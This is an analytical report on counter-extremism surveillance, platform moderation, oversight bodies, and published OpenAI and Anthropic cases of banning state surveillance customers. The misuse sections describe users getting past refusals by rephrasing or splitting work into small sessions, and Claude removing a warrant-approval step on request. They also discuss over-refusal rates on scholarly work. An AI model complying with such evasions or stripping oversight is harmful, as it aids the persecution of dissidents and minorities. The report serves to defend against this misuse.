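| Explain how it adds and removes names | Published an explanation in November 2024 |
| Publish how many names are in each tier and how many it adds and removes | Had not published the totals or the removals by February 2026 |
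| Explain how it measures the accuracy of its enforcement | Says it carries out audits, but declined to publish its methods |
| Tell users when a removal follows a government's request | Has improved notices for formal reports that allege a breach of local law |

Meta worries that people who know its internal rules in detail will get around them. That is a reason to keep some instructions to moderators private, but a weak reason to withhold the number of names on a list.

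### The EU's one-hour orders

*Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), which has applied since June 2022, lets public authorities in the European Union order a platform to remove terrorist content within one hour. It covers material that incites or solicits terrorist offences, invites people to take part in a terrorist group, glorifies terrorist activities, or gives instructions for weapons and attacks. The material must create a danger that somebody will commit further offences. If it comes from a group on the EU's terrorist list, that is an important but not decisive factor in the assessment.

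The regulation exempts material that people share for education, journalism, art or research, or to raise awareness against terrorism. It also doesn't treat radical or controversial opinions in political debate as terrorist content. Whoever applies the regulation must consider a post's wording and context, so users don't have to prove their good intentions in a caption, as they in effect must under Meta's rule. The regulation doesn't cover private messages.

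An authority must give reasons for each order and identify the exact address of the content. The platform and the user can both challenge the order in court. If the platform has its main European office in another member state, either can also ask the authority there to examine the order. If that authority finds a serious or manifest breach of the regulation or of fundamental rights, the order loses its legal effect.

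These are real safeguards, but most of them operate after the content has been removed. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a study by the EU's fundamental rights agency, reports that before the regulation, states that could order removals typically did so during criminal proceedings, with a judge or prosecutor involved. Now the police can issue orders themselves, as they do in Germany. The study cites a warning from the European Court of Human Rights that judicial review may not be enough to prevent abuse if it happens only afterwards and on request. When the EU adopted the regulation, civil society critics quoted by EUbusiness objected that its exemptions would mean little without judicial control. Platforms also have an incentive to remove too much, because systematic breaches can cost them up to 4 per cent of their turnover.

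Authorities have used the orders unevenly. Member states issued 349 between June 2022 and the end of 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Removal of terrorist content online* (2024). The Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation* reports that Germany alone issued 482 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, while Irish police issued one in 2025. X withheld three accounts and 12 posts in the EU under such orders in 2025, according to its *TERREG Report 2025*.

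Platforms remove far more on their own initiative. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reports in *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) that German hosting companies removed 10,562 items in 2025 through the measures the regulation requires of companies exposed to terrorist content. They received 42 complaints from users and reinstated the content in seven cases. With only one complaint for every 250 removals, these figures can't show how many of the other removals were mistaken. Some users probably don't notice a removal, and others may not want to argue with a company that has called their post terrorist.

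### Requests that are not orders

The number of German orders halved because more platforms now remove content at the referral stage. Before issuing an order, the federal police usually send a referral, which points out a post and asks the company to review it. heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026) reports that these referrals are increasing rapidly. Europol, the EU's police agency, has sent its own referrals since 2015.

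Referrals are quick, and a platform can refuse one without breaking the law. If a post clearly violates the platform's published rules, the referral only helps the platform find it sooner. But the legal safeguards for orders, such as written reasons and review by a second country, don't apply to requests that a platform accepts voluntarily. The fall in orders may therefore mean that the police have more influence over what stays online, with less scrutiny.

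Users are also unlikely to learn that an official was involved. In the Öcalan case, the Board asked Meta to tell users when a removal followed a government's request, and to publish how many government requests it receives that cite its own rules rather than national law. Meta has made progress mostly on the first. In its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) says that notification rates rose by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram over a year. Nearly everyone whose content Meta restricts for breaking a local law now gets a notice. These notices don't help users whose posts an official has reported for breaching Meta's own rules, which is how a government would avoid citing a law.

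Under the 2021 revision of the Santa Clara Principles, companies should disclose both kinds of state involvement. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), which summarises a discussion held by a coalition of companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, recommends that reports explain when companies accept or reject government requests. Participants also warned that governments increasingly want access to shared databases, and that vague legal definitions could allow a safety tool to be used for repression.

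### What sets moderation apart

Despite these faults, moderation differs from the searches in Xinjiang in ways that an AI company can ask about. Moderators mostly act on content. GIFCT's database holds no user data, and an EU removal order specifies a web address. Platforms also suspend people, and sometimes whole networks. In June 2020, Facebook removed 220 accounts linked to the American "boogaloo" movement in one operation, along with 106 groups. But a platform needs a user's identity only to manage the account. A customer who wants the names and home towns of the people behind the posts is asking for something moderation doesn't require.

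A moderation system also has to distinguish support for a group from reporting on it or condemning it. Platforms often get this wrong, but they have written exceptions for reporting and condemnation, and their labelling instructions should contain examples. A contractor looking for anybody interested in a banned movement doesn't need to make that distinction.

Published figures are weaker evidence of legitimacy on their own, since repressive states publish their totals too. Figures on reversed removals, such as those the German regulator publishes for hosting companies, are stronger evidence because a persecuting agency gains little by publicizing its mistakes.

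A platform can also reverse most of its enforcement decisions. The post about Öcalan was restored after ten weeks, which was too long, but nobody had gone to prison. A platform can restore removed content only while it still has it, and some companies delete it after a set period. Nor can a platform undo the effects of giving a user's details to the police once officers have acted on them.

A platform can have all of these features and still enforce a bad rule. A platform in a repressive state could ban posts about prayer as extremist, notify every user, hear every appeal and publish the results. The AI company would still have to reject that definition of extremism.

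### Where platforms fall short

The errors affect some groups more than others. The EU's rights agency interviewed 62 officials, platform employees and outside experts, and concluded that moderation can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. Interviews can't show how large the difference is, but there is some reason to expect one, since the shared database began with groups that were nearly all Islamist. A Twitter employee quoted by Just Security acknowledged that strict enforcement against Islamic State could also catch innocent accounts, such as Arabic-language broadcasters, and said that society generally accepted this.

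Some rules also extend well beyond violence. In *Blurred Boundaries*, a study commissioned by the Dutch government, van Ginkel, Mehra and colleagues (2025) tested whether anyone could reliably detect "implicit extremist content", which hides its meaning in jokes, memes or coded emojis. Their trial indicators included links to extremist groups and "presumed intent to cause harm", and they added questions to protect satire, art and legitimate debate. Extremists do use coded language to evade moderators, but a classifier that has to presume intent is guessing at what people think. Without those questions, its instructions would start to resemble a list of suspicious signs.

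The same study criticises technology companies for investing in automated detection while cutting the number of human moderators. The platforms approached for the study declined to be interviewed, so outsiders know too little about their side of the work.

Companies are also starting to share more than hashes, and the Global Network Initiative says the industry is moving quickly towards exchanging links, usernames and other identifiers. Its participants suggested safeguards such as storing less data, blocking bulk downloads, requiring human review of high-risk matches and letting people contest an entry. One participant thought that refusing to use such tools would probably carry greater human rights risks, particularly for children. But sharing usernames shifts the focus from content towards people, so a platform might close someone's account because of a post on another platform that none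 of its own staff have seen.

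## What kind of oversight makes a difference?

When a platform closes an account by mistake, the user needs someone who can review the case and reverse the decision. How many people need this depends on how rare terrorist posts are, as well as on how good the software is. Suppose that 1,000 of a million posts are terrorist, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 950 terrorist posts and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of its flags are right. Its supplier could still truthfully call it 99 per cent accurate, because it sorts nearly 990,000 of the million posts correctly.

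If a platform deletes everything the detector flags, it removes nearly 10,000 harmless posts, but users can appeal and the platform can restore them. If the police open a file on the author of each flagged post, and every post has a different author, they hold files on 9,990 people who did nothing wrong. Those people can't appeal because nobody has told them about the files. A file may come up when its subject next applies for a job or crosses a border, and the officer reading it may not know that it was opened because of a detector's score.

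The police could reduce the number of harmless posts wrongly flagged by raising the score at which the detector flags a post. A stricter setting might catch only 600 of the terrorist posts but wrongly flag only 100 harmless ones, so 86 per cent of the flags would be right. However, it would miss 400 terrorist posts instead of 50.

They could also search fewer places. In a known Islamic State channel where half of 1,000 posts are terrorist, the original detector would flag 475 terrorist posts and five harmless ones, so 99 per cent of its flags would be right. This is a practical reason to make the police show a judge their grounds for suspicion before they search, because the same software makes far fewer mistakes when those grounds are good.

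### How accurate are real systems?

Extremist text may be even rarer than in this example. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about one in 2,000 documents in their sample of the Dolma training data is extremist. They consider this a lower bound because they could not properly recheck the documents their first model rejected, and they warn that the estimate is unstable because extremist documents are so rare. At that rate, only 4.5 per cent of the hypothetical detector's flags would be correct.

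Real language models can wrongly flag a much smaller share of harmless documents than the imaginary detector does. Gemma 4 flagged so few documents that it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.15 per cent of the harmless ones. Yet only a third of the flagged texts that Mattheis read closely were extremist, because there was so little extremist text to find.

A model's overall accuracy score can also hide a political lean. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tested this by giving models personas from the four corners of a political compass and asking them to identify hate speech, both in text alone and in text with images. Overall accuracy barely changed, but models given libertarian-left personas almost always caught the largest or second-largest share of the hate speech and wrongly flagged more harmless content. The differences were often only a few percentage points,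 though they were consistent across models. These figures don't carry over directly to terrorism, which is much rarer online than hate speech is in test sets. Still, flagging one additional percent of a million posts would mean 10,000 more flags.

There is less evidence for other languages and movements. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremists' coded language, notes that the few datasets for detecting radical content cover a narrow range of ideologies and languages. One recent dataset, Counter, contains mostly jihadist and alt-right material in English, French and Arabic. What counts as radical also varies with the language, the ideology and the forum. A contractor who quotes an accuracy figure from such a dataset has therefore shown very little about how well a Uyghur classifier works. An AI company should ask for error rates for each group, measured on the customer's own material by people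 who read the language.

### What the UN's expert asks for

Ben Saul, the UN Special Rapporteur, launched a position paper on AI in counter-terrorism in New York in October 2025. The United Nations' *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism* (2026), a briefing note for a later discussion of the paper in Geneva, lists the rights at stake, from privacy and religion to liberty and life. It also warns that companies profiting from the AI boom may overstate the benefits, and that many of these systems are unproven in real conditions.

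Saul writes that new technologies have already "unleashed new waves of human rights violations" against journalists, political opponents and civil society, and that "there is good reason to expect the same from AI". These passages appear in Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable*, written by staff of two campaigning organisations, Privacy International and Statewatch. He is arguing here from earlier tools such as spyware, though Xinjiang's IJOP suggests that the comparison is fair. He also criticises the UN Security Council for urging states to adopt new technologies without enough regard to the risks, even in states without independent courts or democratic oversight. Starling Lab (2026), a research group whose evidence the paper cites, quotes the paper's warning that mass surveillance with AI can lead to the suppression of dissidents and minorities.

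His main safeguards, as he set them out to Baroni (2026), in *UN Special Rapporteur Ben Saul*, are these:

- laws written specifically for AI in national security and counter-terrorism
- effective human control, and systems whose results officials can explain, so that people can complain and obtain a remedy
- checks on human rights risks throughout a system's life, by the companies that develop it as well as the governments that use it
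- independent overseers, such as an AI regulator or an ombudsperson, with "the power, resources, and expertise" to monitor secret uses

Saul particularly objects to exemptions. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI that governments use exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, though he thinks the law is "otherwise quite good". The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI has similar gaps, and according to Just Security, seven of the 14 African countries in one survey limit their data protection laws on grounds of national security.

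Governments have a reason to want secrecy, since a suspect who knows how a system picks people can evade it. That would justify letting a judge examine the system in private, but not having no judge. Privacy International goes further than Saul and wants governments to show that they can comply with human rights law before they deploy such systems. Many states would fail that test, including some that face real attacks, but they are also the states where a person the software wrongly flags has the least chance of getting the mistake corrected.

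### Six parts that a company can check

A customer who says its work is "subject to oversight" tells an AI company as little as one who says its targets are "extremists". The company can break the oversight claim into parts and ask for evidence of each.

| Part | What the customer should be able to show | A hollow version |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | An order from a judge or another outside body, with reasons, for a particular person or group | A senior officer's signature, or one order covering a whole region |
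| Notice | Letters telling people what officials did, at the latest when an investigation ends | Investigations that never officially end |
| Appeal | Decisions by somebody who did not make the first one and can see the evidence | The same office rereading its own file |
| Remedy | Cases in which officials deleted a file, released somebody or paid compensation | A body that can only express regret |
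| Audit records | A log of every search, flag and decision, which outsiders can inspect | A log that only the agency reads |
| Public reporting | Regular figures on flags, outcomes and mistakes | Totals of arrests |

The parts of oversight depend on each other. Someone who receives no notice won't appeal, and an appeal body without logs can't find out why a system flagged them. Prior authorisation matters most where the first step is detention or a secret file, because later review can't give back months spent in a cell. Platforms can mostly do without it, since a moderator can restore a removed post.

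American surveillance shows how logs and published figures can help oversight. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and the FBI could search them for information about Americans. The FBI has admitted that it improperly searched for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the official count of FBI searches for information about Americans fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. These totals don't show whether any search was justified, but changes in them can give outsiders a reason to ask.

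If a supplier relies on its customer's own courts to provide a remedy, there may be no remedy. A UN programme offers governments goTravel, software that screens air passengers. The programme has no human rights monitoring and leaves complaints to each country's system. Azerbaijan was among the countries preparing to use the software. The UN advised its government on legislation and in 2022 helped open a centre for analysing passenger data. Amnesty International later reported that Azerbaijan had imprisoned 300 political activists. The software was not live there and did not cause those arrests, but a Just Security article argues that working with the UN may have lent the government legitimacy. The article also warns that states could exchange their own watchlists and so bypass the few bodies that can correct one, such as the Ombudsperson for the UN's terrorist list and the commission that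 checks Interpol's files.

### Why a human reviewer is not enough

Suppliers often answer worries about errors by promising that a person will check every flag. The detector in the opening example produces 10,940 flags per million posts. At five minutes each, one person would need nearly 23 working weeks to check them. At 30 seconds each, the job would take a little over two weeks, but half a minute isn't long enough to work out whether a Uyghur proverb is a threat.

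Even a conscientious reviewer leaves many errors. A reviewer who judges nine in ten flags correctly, for terrorist and harmless posts alike, would confirm 855 terrorist posts and 999 harmless ones, so more than half of the people in the police files would still be innocent. A second, equally accurate reviewer who decides independently would reduce this to about 770 terrorist posts and 100 harmless ones. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the same jokes and quotations confuse both reviewers, and a reviewer who knows a colleague's decision will tend to agree with it.

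An AI company can therefore check a customer's oversight by asking how often its reviewers overrule the software. With a detector like this one, an honest reviewer rejects roughly nine flags out of ten. If reviewers confirm nearly every flag, either the detector is far better than anyone has shown it to be, or nobody is really reviewing. Reviewers also need to be free to reject flags. In Xinjiang, officials who cleared too many people had reason to fear for themselves.

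Data protection laws often forbid fully automated decisions with serious effects, with narrow exceptions. An official who clicks "confirm" without reviewing a decision can take it outside that rule. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a 2023 case about credit scores, holding that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. But Privacy International points out that many countries exclude police and intelligence agencies from these laws altogether.

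Privacy International also argues that an AI assessment alone should never be grounds for reasonable suspicion, because such assessments are only probabilities. The same reasoning would rule out suspicion based on a witness's word alone, since witnesses can be mistaken. A better reason is that a flag with a 9 per cent chance of being right is weak evidence, and an officer who sees only the word "flagged" won't know that.

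### A watchdog without a quorum

Oversight can also stop working while the body responsible still exists. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether counter-terrorism programmes respect people's rights. Its members may read classified records, and this access let them help expose misuse of Section 702. The board is meant to have five members from both parties, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for six-year terms. It needs three members for a quorum.

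In early 2025 President Trump dismissed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The chair was already due to leave, so only one member remained, the Republican Beth Williams. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that the board could no longer open or close projects, although its staff could continue work the members had already approved.

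A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful in May 2025. Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), suspended that ruling while it considered whether Congress had ever restricted the president's power to remove members. That October the court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar dispute over the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The Supreme Court ruled in late June 2026 that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. In November James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the appeals court to protect the board, but the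 June ruling makes that much harder.

An AI company that checked only whether the board existed would have noticed no change, because the board still has staff and publishes reports. In April 2026, days before Section 702 was due to expire, the staff issued a report that largely praised the programme. They suggested that the drop in FBI searches for Americans might reflect hesitation that could let threats go unnoticed. Williams also published an article urging Congress to renew the law. A full board had split three to two over the programme in 2023, and the majority wanted a court to approve FBI searches for Americans. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called the 2026 report "a BethCLOB report". The board's spokesperson answered that the staff were following rules that a full board had adopted in October 2024.

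The staff can still criticise an agency. PCLOB's *Events and Press* summarises another of their 2026 reports, which found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks rigour and has little influence on where the bureau's resources go. But that finding is mainly about effectiveness. The board had already lost its quorum when Trump issued NSPM-7, his memorandum on political violence. Without a quorum, it can't open a new project on how the task forces are using the memorandum, although the staff might be able to examine some of this through their existing project on domestic terrorism.

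The court that supervises Section 702 has also become harder to follow. The secret court renewed the government's authority under the provision on 17 March 2026, so officials can compel American technology companies to help until March 2027, although the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* treats the provision as repealed. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to finish reviewing the ruling for release. By late November its release was 72 days overdue, and the privacy group EPIC had sued to obtain the ruling, according to Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*. Congress was meanwhile deciding whether to renew the law. Prior authorisation still exists, but neither the public nor a company that receives an order can read the court's reasons.

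### What Britain does differently

Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, Jonathan Hall, also fills a one-person post, but his has held up better. The law requires the Home Secretary to appoint a reviewer, who must report every year on how the main terrorism laws are working, and to put those reports before Parliament. Hall can see secret material and publicly criticises ministers, as he did over their 2024 definition of extremism. In 2015 his predecessor David Anderson recommended that judges approve interception warrants, which only ministers had signed until then. Parliament adopted a version of this the following year, and most of these warrants now need approval from both a minister and a senior judge.

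The reviewer can't stop an operation or compensate anyone, so he would not count as oversight on his own. He is useful because other bodies hold those powers. Judges approve warrants, and a special tribunal hears complaints about surveillance and can cancel warrants, order agencies to destroy records and award compensation. The system's main weakness is that British agencies generally don't tell people they were under surveillance, even years later, so few know they have anything to complain about.

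The British post isn't secure either. The Home Secretary chooses the reviewer and decides whether to reappoint them, and the post stood empty for more than six months between 2018 and 2019. Anyone judging a country's oversight therefore has to look at how it has worked recently, including when an overseer last published something the government disliked and whether they kept the job.

### The UN strategy review of 2026

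The UN General Assembly reviews its Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy every two or three years, and the 2026 review gave states an opportunity to ask more of one another. Saul and civil society groups wanted the new text to strengthen oversight, including of AI. By Saul's account, the negotiations moved in the opposite direction. On 8 June the United States circulated a shorter draft that removed important references to privacy, surveillance, human rights and his mandate. It kept provisions on AI, biometrics, watchlists and passenger data, and expanded some of them. The US called the existing text "bloated, outdated and lacks focus". Saul has a stake in the dispute because the draft cut references to his mandate, but he concedes that the 28-page resolution could be trimmed.

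On 1 July, 141 states voted to renew the 2023 text instead of taking up the American draft. Only Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against. The renewed text kept the references to human rights, oversight and accountability. Proposals to add loosely defined concepts of "non-violent extremism" and separatism failed, so a ministry can't cite the strategy as authority for targeting peaceful groups.

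But the renewed text has no mechanism for checking whether states do what they promise. It also repeats the 2023 call for states to make more use of AI against terrorism and adds no new safeguards.

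## What can an AI provider see, and what gave repression away in known cases?

UN experts and courts usually learn about a surveillance system only after officials have used it. The company whose AI model helped design the system may know sooner, because the customer typed the sales pitch or code into the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have published cases in which they banned such customers. Google's reports concentrate on hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, covers reconnaissance, social engineering and malware. Microsoft learned from the Guardian what an Israeli intelligence unit was storing on its cloud.

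### OpenAI's cases

In February 2025 OpenAI banned a group of accounts that were writing sales pitches for a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), the pitches promised that the tool would read posts on platforms such as X, Telegram and Reddit, pick out calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. The operators also had ChatGPT proofread claims that results had already gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

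The same group of accounts asked ChatGPT to translate announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities. A Uyghur exile group might request the same translation to draw more people. The sales pitch removed doubt about the purpose by identifying who would receive the information.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) includes two cases that are closer to counter-extremism. One user wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan six platforms for "extremist speech, and ethnic, religious, and political content". A moderation company might look for extremist speech too, but this tool would also target ethnic, religious and political content whether or not it was extremist.

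Another user, "likely connected to a government entity", asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling. OpenAI called this group "an otherwise undefined category". Police may have good reason to check whether a bombing suspect has bought a train ticket, but this proposal started with an ethnic group instead of a named suspect and an offence.

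OpenAI later described the link to the government more firmly. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) says that "Chinese government entities" had asked for help with the proposal, without the qualifier "likely". The company may have learned more by then, but it published no new evidence.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described an account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the refusal had not stopped the operation.

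This user's other reports described ways of silencing critics of the Chinese Communist Party, and OpenAI's investigators searched the open web for signs that these methods had been used. The user had written about spreading a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian was dead. The investigators found an X account calling itself his funeral committee that had posted an obituary in August 2023. They could not prove who ran the account, but the matching post is much better evidence than the user's claims in a status report.

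In a case from June 2026, users made a less specific request. They asked for the concept of a system that would automatically collect "harmful" information posted by "key persons" and send out risk alerts. Those terms don't identify whom or what the system would target until an official supplies a list. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, and no ideas for collecting it. The users had also asked for risk assessments of protests and petitioners, which made it easier to guess whom they meant.

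### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July. Several used the language of counter-extremism.

The hardest case to judge involved Uyghurs in Syria. A Chinese-speaking user was gathering information on Uyghur fighters who had joined the new Syrian army, in units that China designates as terrorist. Any intelligence service might want informants near armed groups it considers dangerous, and paying them is ordinary practice. But the user also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom Chinese police could threaten. The user located Uyghur businesses, too, and planned to file mass complaints against exiled Uyghur journalists. Claude drafted recruitment messages in Syrian Arabic, which the user did not speak. It declined several other requests, including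 requests for covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas.

Anthropic linked another group of accounts to Chinese municipal police and state security offices engaged in "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Their daily reports labelled Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism and major human rights organisations as hostile forces. One user asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. When Claude refused to produce a weekly report for another user, the user rephrased the request and got guidance naming ten private citizens to "control". The suggested measures included coercive questioning and close monitoring of their movements.

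A third Chinese operation compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners. The users told Claude to call Falun Gong an "evil cult," the state's label for it. Each file had a section for leverage officials could use against the person.

Anthropic links one operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, which lists the Muslim Brotherhood as a terrorist group. The operation's instructions to Claude described a campaign to dismantle the Brotherhood worldwide, but it also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, journalists, and UN experts who had criticised Emirati conduct in Sudan. A campaign aimed only at the Brotherhood would not have needed files on UN experts.

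In some cases the software revealed its purpose. Two Iranian units used Claude to build tools that fed a shared case-management system called Arman. Each person's file had fields for their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab for "action". A consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, Bamako, used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards and write a dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the step in the dossier tool that required a warrant, and that request was an unusually clear sign that a customer wanted to avoid oversight.

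### Evidence about the work and evidence about the user

Some of the published evidence concerns the work, including its target, data and recipient. The rest suggests only where the user was or what language they spoke.

| Case | Evidence about the work | Evidence about origin only | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest monitoring, OpenAI, February 2025 | Posts on several platforms; Chinese authorities named as recipients | Prompts in Chinese; mainland business hours | Whether the tool worked as described, or ran at all |
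| Social media "probe", OpenAI, October 2025 | Stated government client; religious and political content as targets | Possible VPN from China | Whether an agency used it |
| Travel warnings, OpenAI, October 2025 | Undefined Uyghur category; bookings matched with police records | None published | The technology, and whether an agency used it |
| Silencing critics, OpenAI, February 2026 | Status reports; matching posts online | None needed | Whether operators sent the false complaints they described |
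| "Key persons", OpenAI, June 2026 | Police vocabulary; automatic collection of "harmful" posts | Simplified Chinese; VPNs | Which institution the users worked for |
| Uyghurs in Syria, Anthropic, 2026 | Over 100 WhatsApp groups; relatives in Xinjiang; bids for government contracts | Work in Chinese | Whether the user was a state security contractor (low confidence) |
| "Stability maintenance", Anthropic, 2026 | Named citizens; queries to a government database | Shared VPN exit point | What happened to the ten people named |
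| Intelligence platform, Anthropic, 2026 | Interception code; warrant step removed | Probable location in Bamako | How the Malian agency uses it now |

The evidence about the work would count against a customer of any nationality, but the evidence about origin also fits many harmless people. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so anyone there who uses them has to hide their location, including a lawyer who represents petitioners. Activity during Chinese business hours is even weaker evidence, because mainland China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia. A company may close an account because it doesn't serve the user's country, but that doesn't mean the user was involved in repression.

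A user's statements about a client also need caution, because people who sell surveillance tools exaggerate. The claim about embassies and intelligence agents appeared in marketing copy. It is good evidence that somebody wanted to sell a tool for tracking protesters, but weaker evidence that any embassy received anything. Anthropic's policy bans building such tools, so the intention is enough to violate it.

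Most of these users revealed their purpose by asking for help with proposals and status reports. Managers and buyers want to know whom a system will find and who will receive the results, so these documents describe both. A more careful contractor would ask only for code, in small pieces. One Iranian hacker who targeted people inside Iran did this, presenting the work as ordinary web development. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work across smaller sessions. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling from the two Iranian surveillance units but helped with much of their software.

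Companies therefore look at how accounts behave over time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive. OpenAI says it focuses on patterns of behaviour to avoid disrupting ordinary users.

The published cases can't show how well detection works. OpenAI based its October study on a selection of its bans, and Anthropic chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar users they missed, or how many innocent accounts looked suspicious for a while. Most of the cases involve China or Iran, which may partly reflect where investigators look. A police contractor in a democracy wouldn't need a VPN and might never attract attention.

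### What happens after the ban

AI companies mostly see surveillance systems before anyone runs them. In the October 2025 cases, OpenAI saw only plans and promotional material. In the "Peer Review" case, it also saw code for a tool that ChatGPT had helped to repair but that used a different company's model to read text. The code most often specified an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. It ran the model through Ollama, a program for using AI models on one's own machine. Meta can't monitor downloaded copies of Llama, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code.

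The Malian system also runs on local models. Anthropic closed the consultant's account, which ended the engineering help, but acknowledges that the ban did not affect the finished product. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said other users had moved to open models once Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble. The user in OpenAI's February 2026 case claimed that police teams in their province had experimented with two Chinese open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

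This weakens the case for bans but doesn't defeat it. Open models are some months behind the best closed ones, and building a national interception system is harder than running it. If Anthropic had noticed the Malian project in its first weeks, the consultant would have had to hire engineers or use a weaker model. The company did act in time against a commercial platform that sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political leaning, banning the account in June 2026 while the project was still a pilot.

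Speed matters more as AI reduces the staff that surveillance needs. Anthropic describes a Chinese religious affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. Klein told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper rather than changing whom governments target. Cheaper surveillance may still lead police to start visiting people whom officials had been too busy to investigate.

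### Refusing the wrong people

A company that tightens its safeguards in response to these cases will also turn away some people who work against violence. For example, an exile group might monitor Telegram channels, translate protest announcements and keep records on officials who ran detention centres. Its staff may use VPNs because they fear their own government, and they would resemble the people who persecute them if the company looked only at origin.

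A safety test can also mistake dissidents for extremists. The moderation prompt in *XGUARD* (2025), a benchmark for extremist content, scores texts for severity from 0 to 4. One example with the top score begins "Join the resistance!" and announces a plan "to take down the regime". The example doesn't mention violence, and democrats in many dictatorships could have written it. A classifier built on that prompt would give their leaflets the same score as the worst terrorist propaganda.

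There is some evidence on how often models refuse harmless or scholarly work, though it comes from neighbouring subjects:

- *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) ran 40,800 tests on six models, and they refused in only 0.07 per cent of them. The highest rate for restricted books was DeepSeek-V3's, at 0.29 per cent.
- *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used material from Wikipedia articles, and found refusal rates of 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 per cent for GPT-5.
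- In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), some models refused to edit texts that contained hate speech or other offensive material, and the researchers left those texts out of their analysis.

These rates look low, but refusals may fall mostly on the texts that matter. If a scholar asks a model to label 10,000 posts and it refuses the 200 most violent, the study will understate how violent the movement is, whereas losing 200 at random would hardly affect the results. None of these tests measures refusals on the tasks that counter-extremism workers bring, such as labelling recruitment videos, translating a militant's speech or writing imitation propaganda to train a classifier. A company could run such a test with tasks supplied by moderators and researchers, and publish the results by language.

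Wrongful bans are probably worse than refusals, because they can cut off all of an organisation's work. Persecutors could also try to cause them. The user in OpenAI's February 2026 case described provoking a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguing on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but it found that X had restricted his account. Persecutors could similarly report an exile group to an AI company as terrorists. Companies also pass warnings to each other, as OpenAI did when it tipped off Anthropic about political astroturfing in Kenya. Sharing warnings catches people who switch suppliers, but it could also lead other companies to repeat a wrongful ban.

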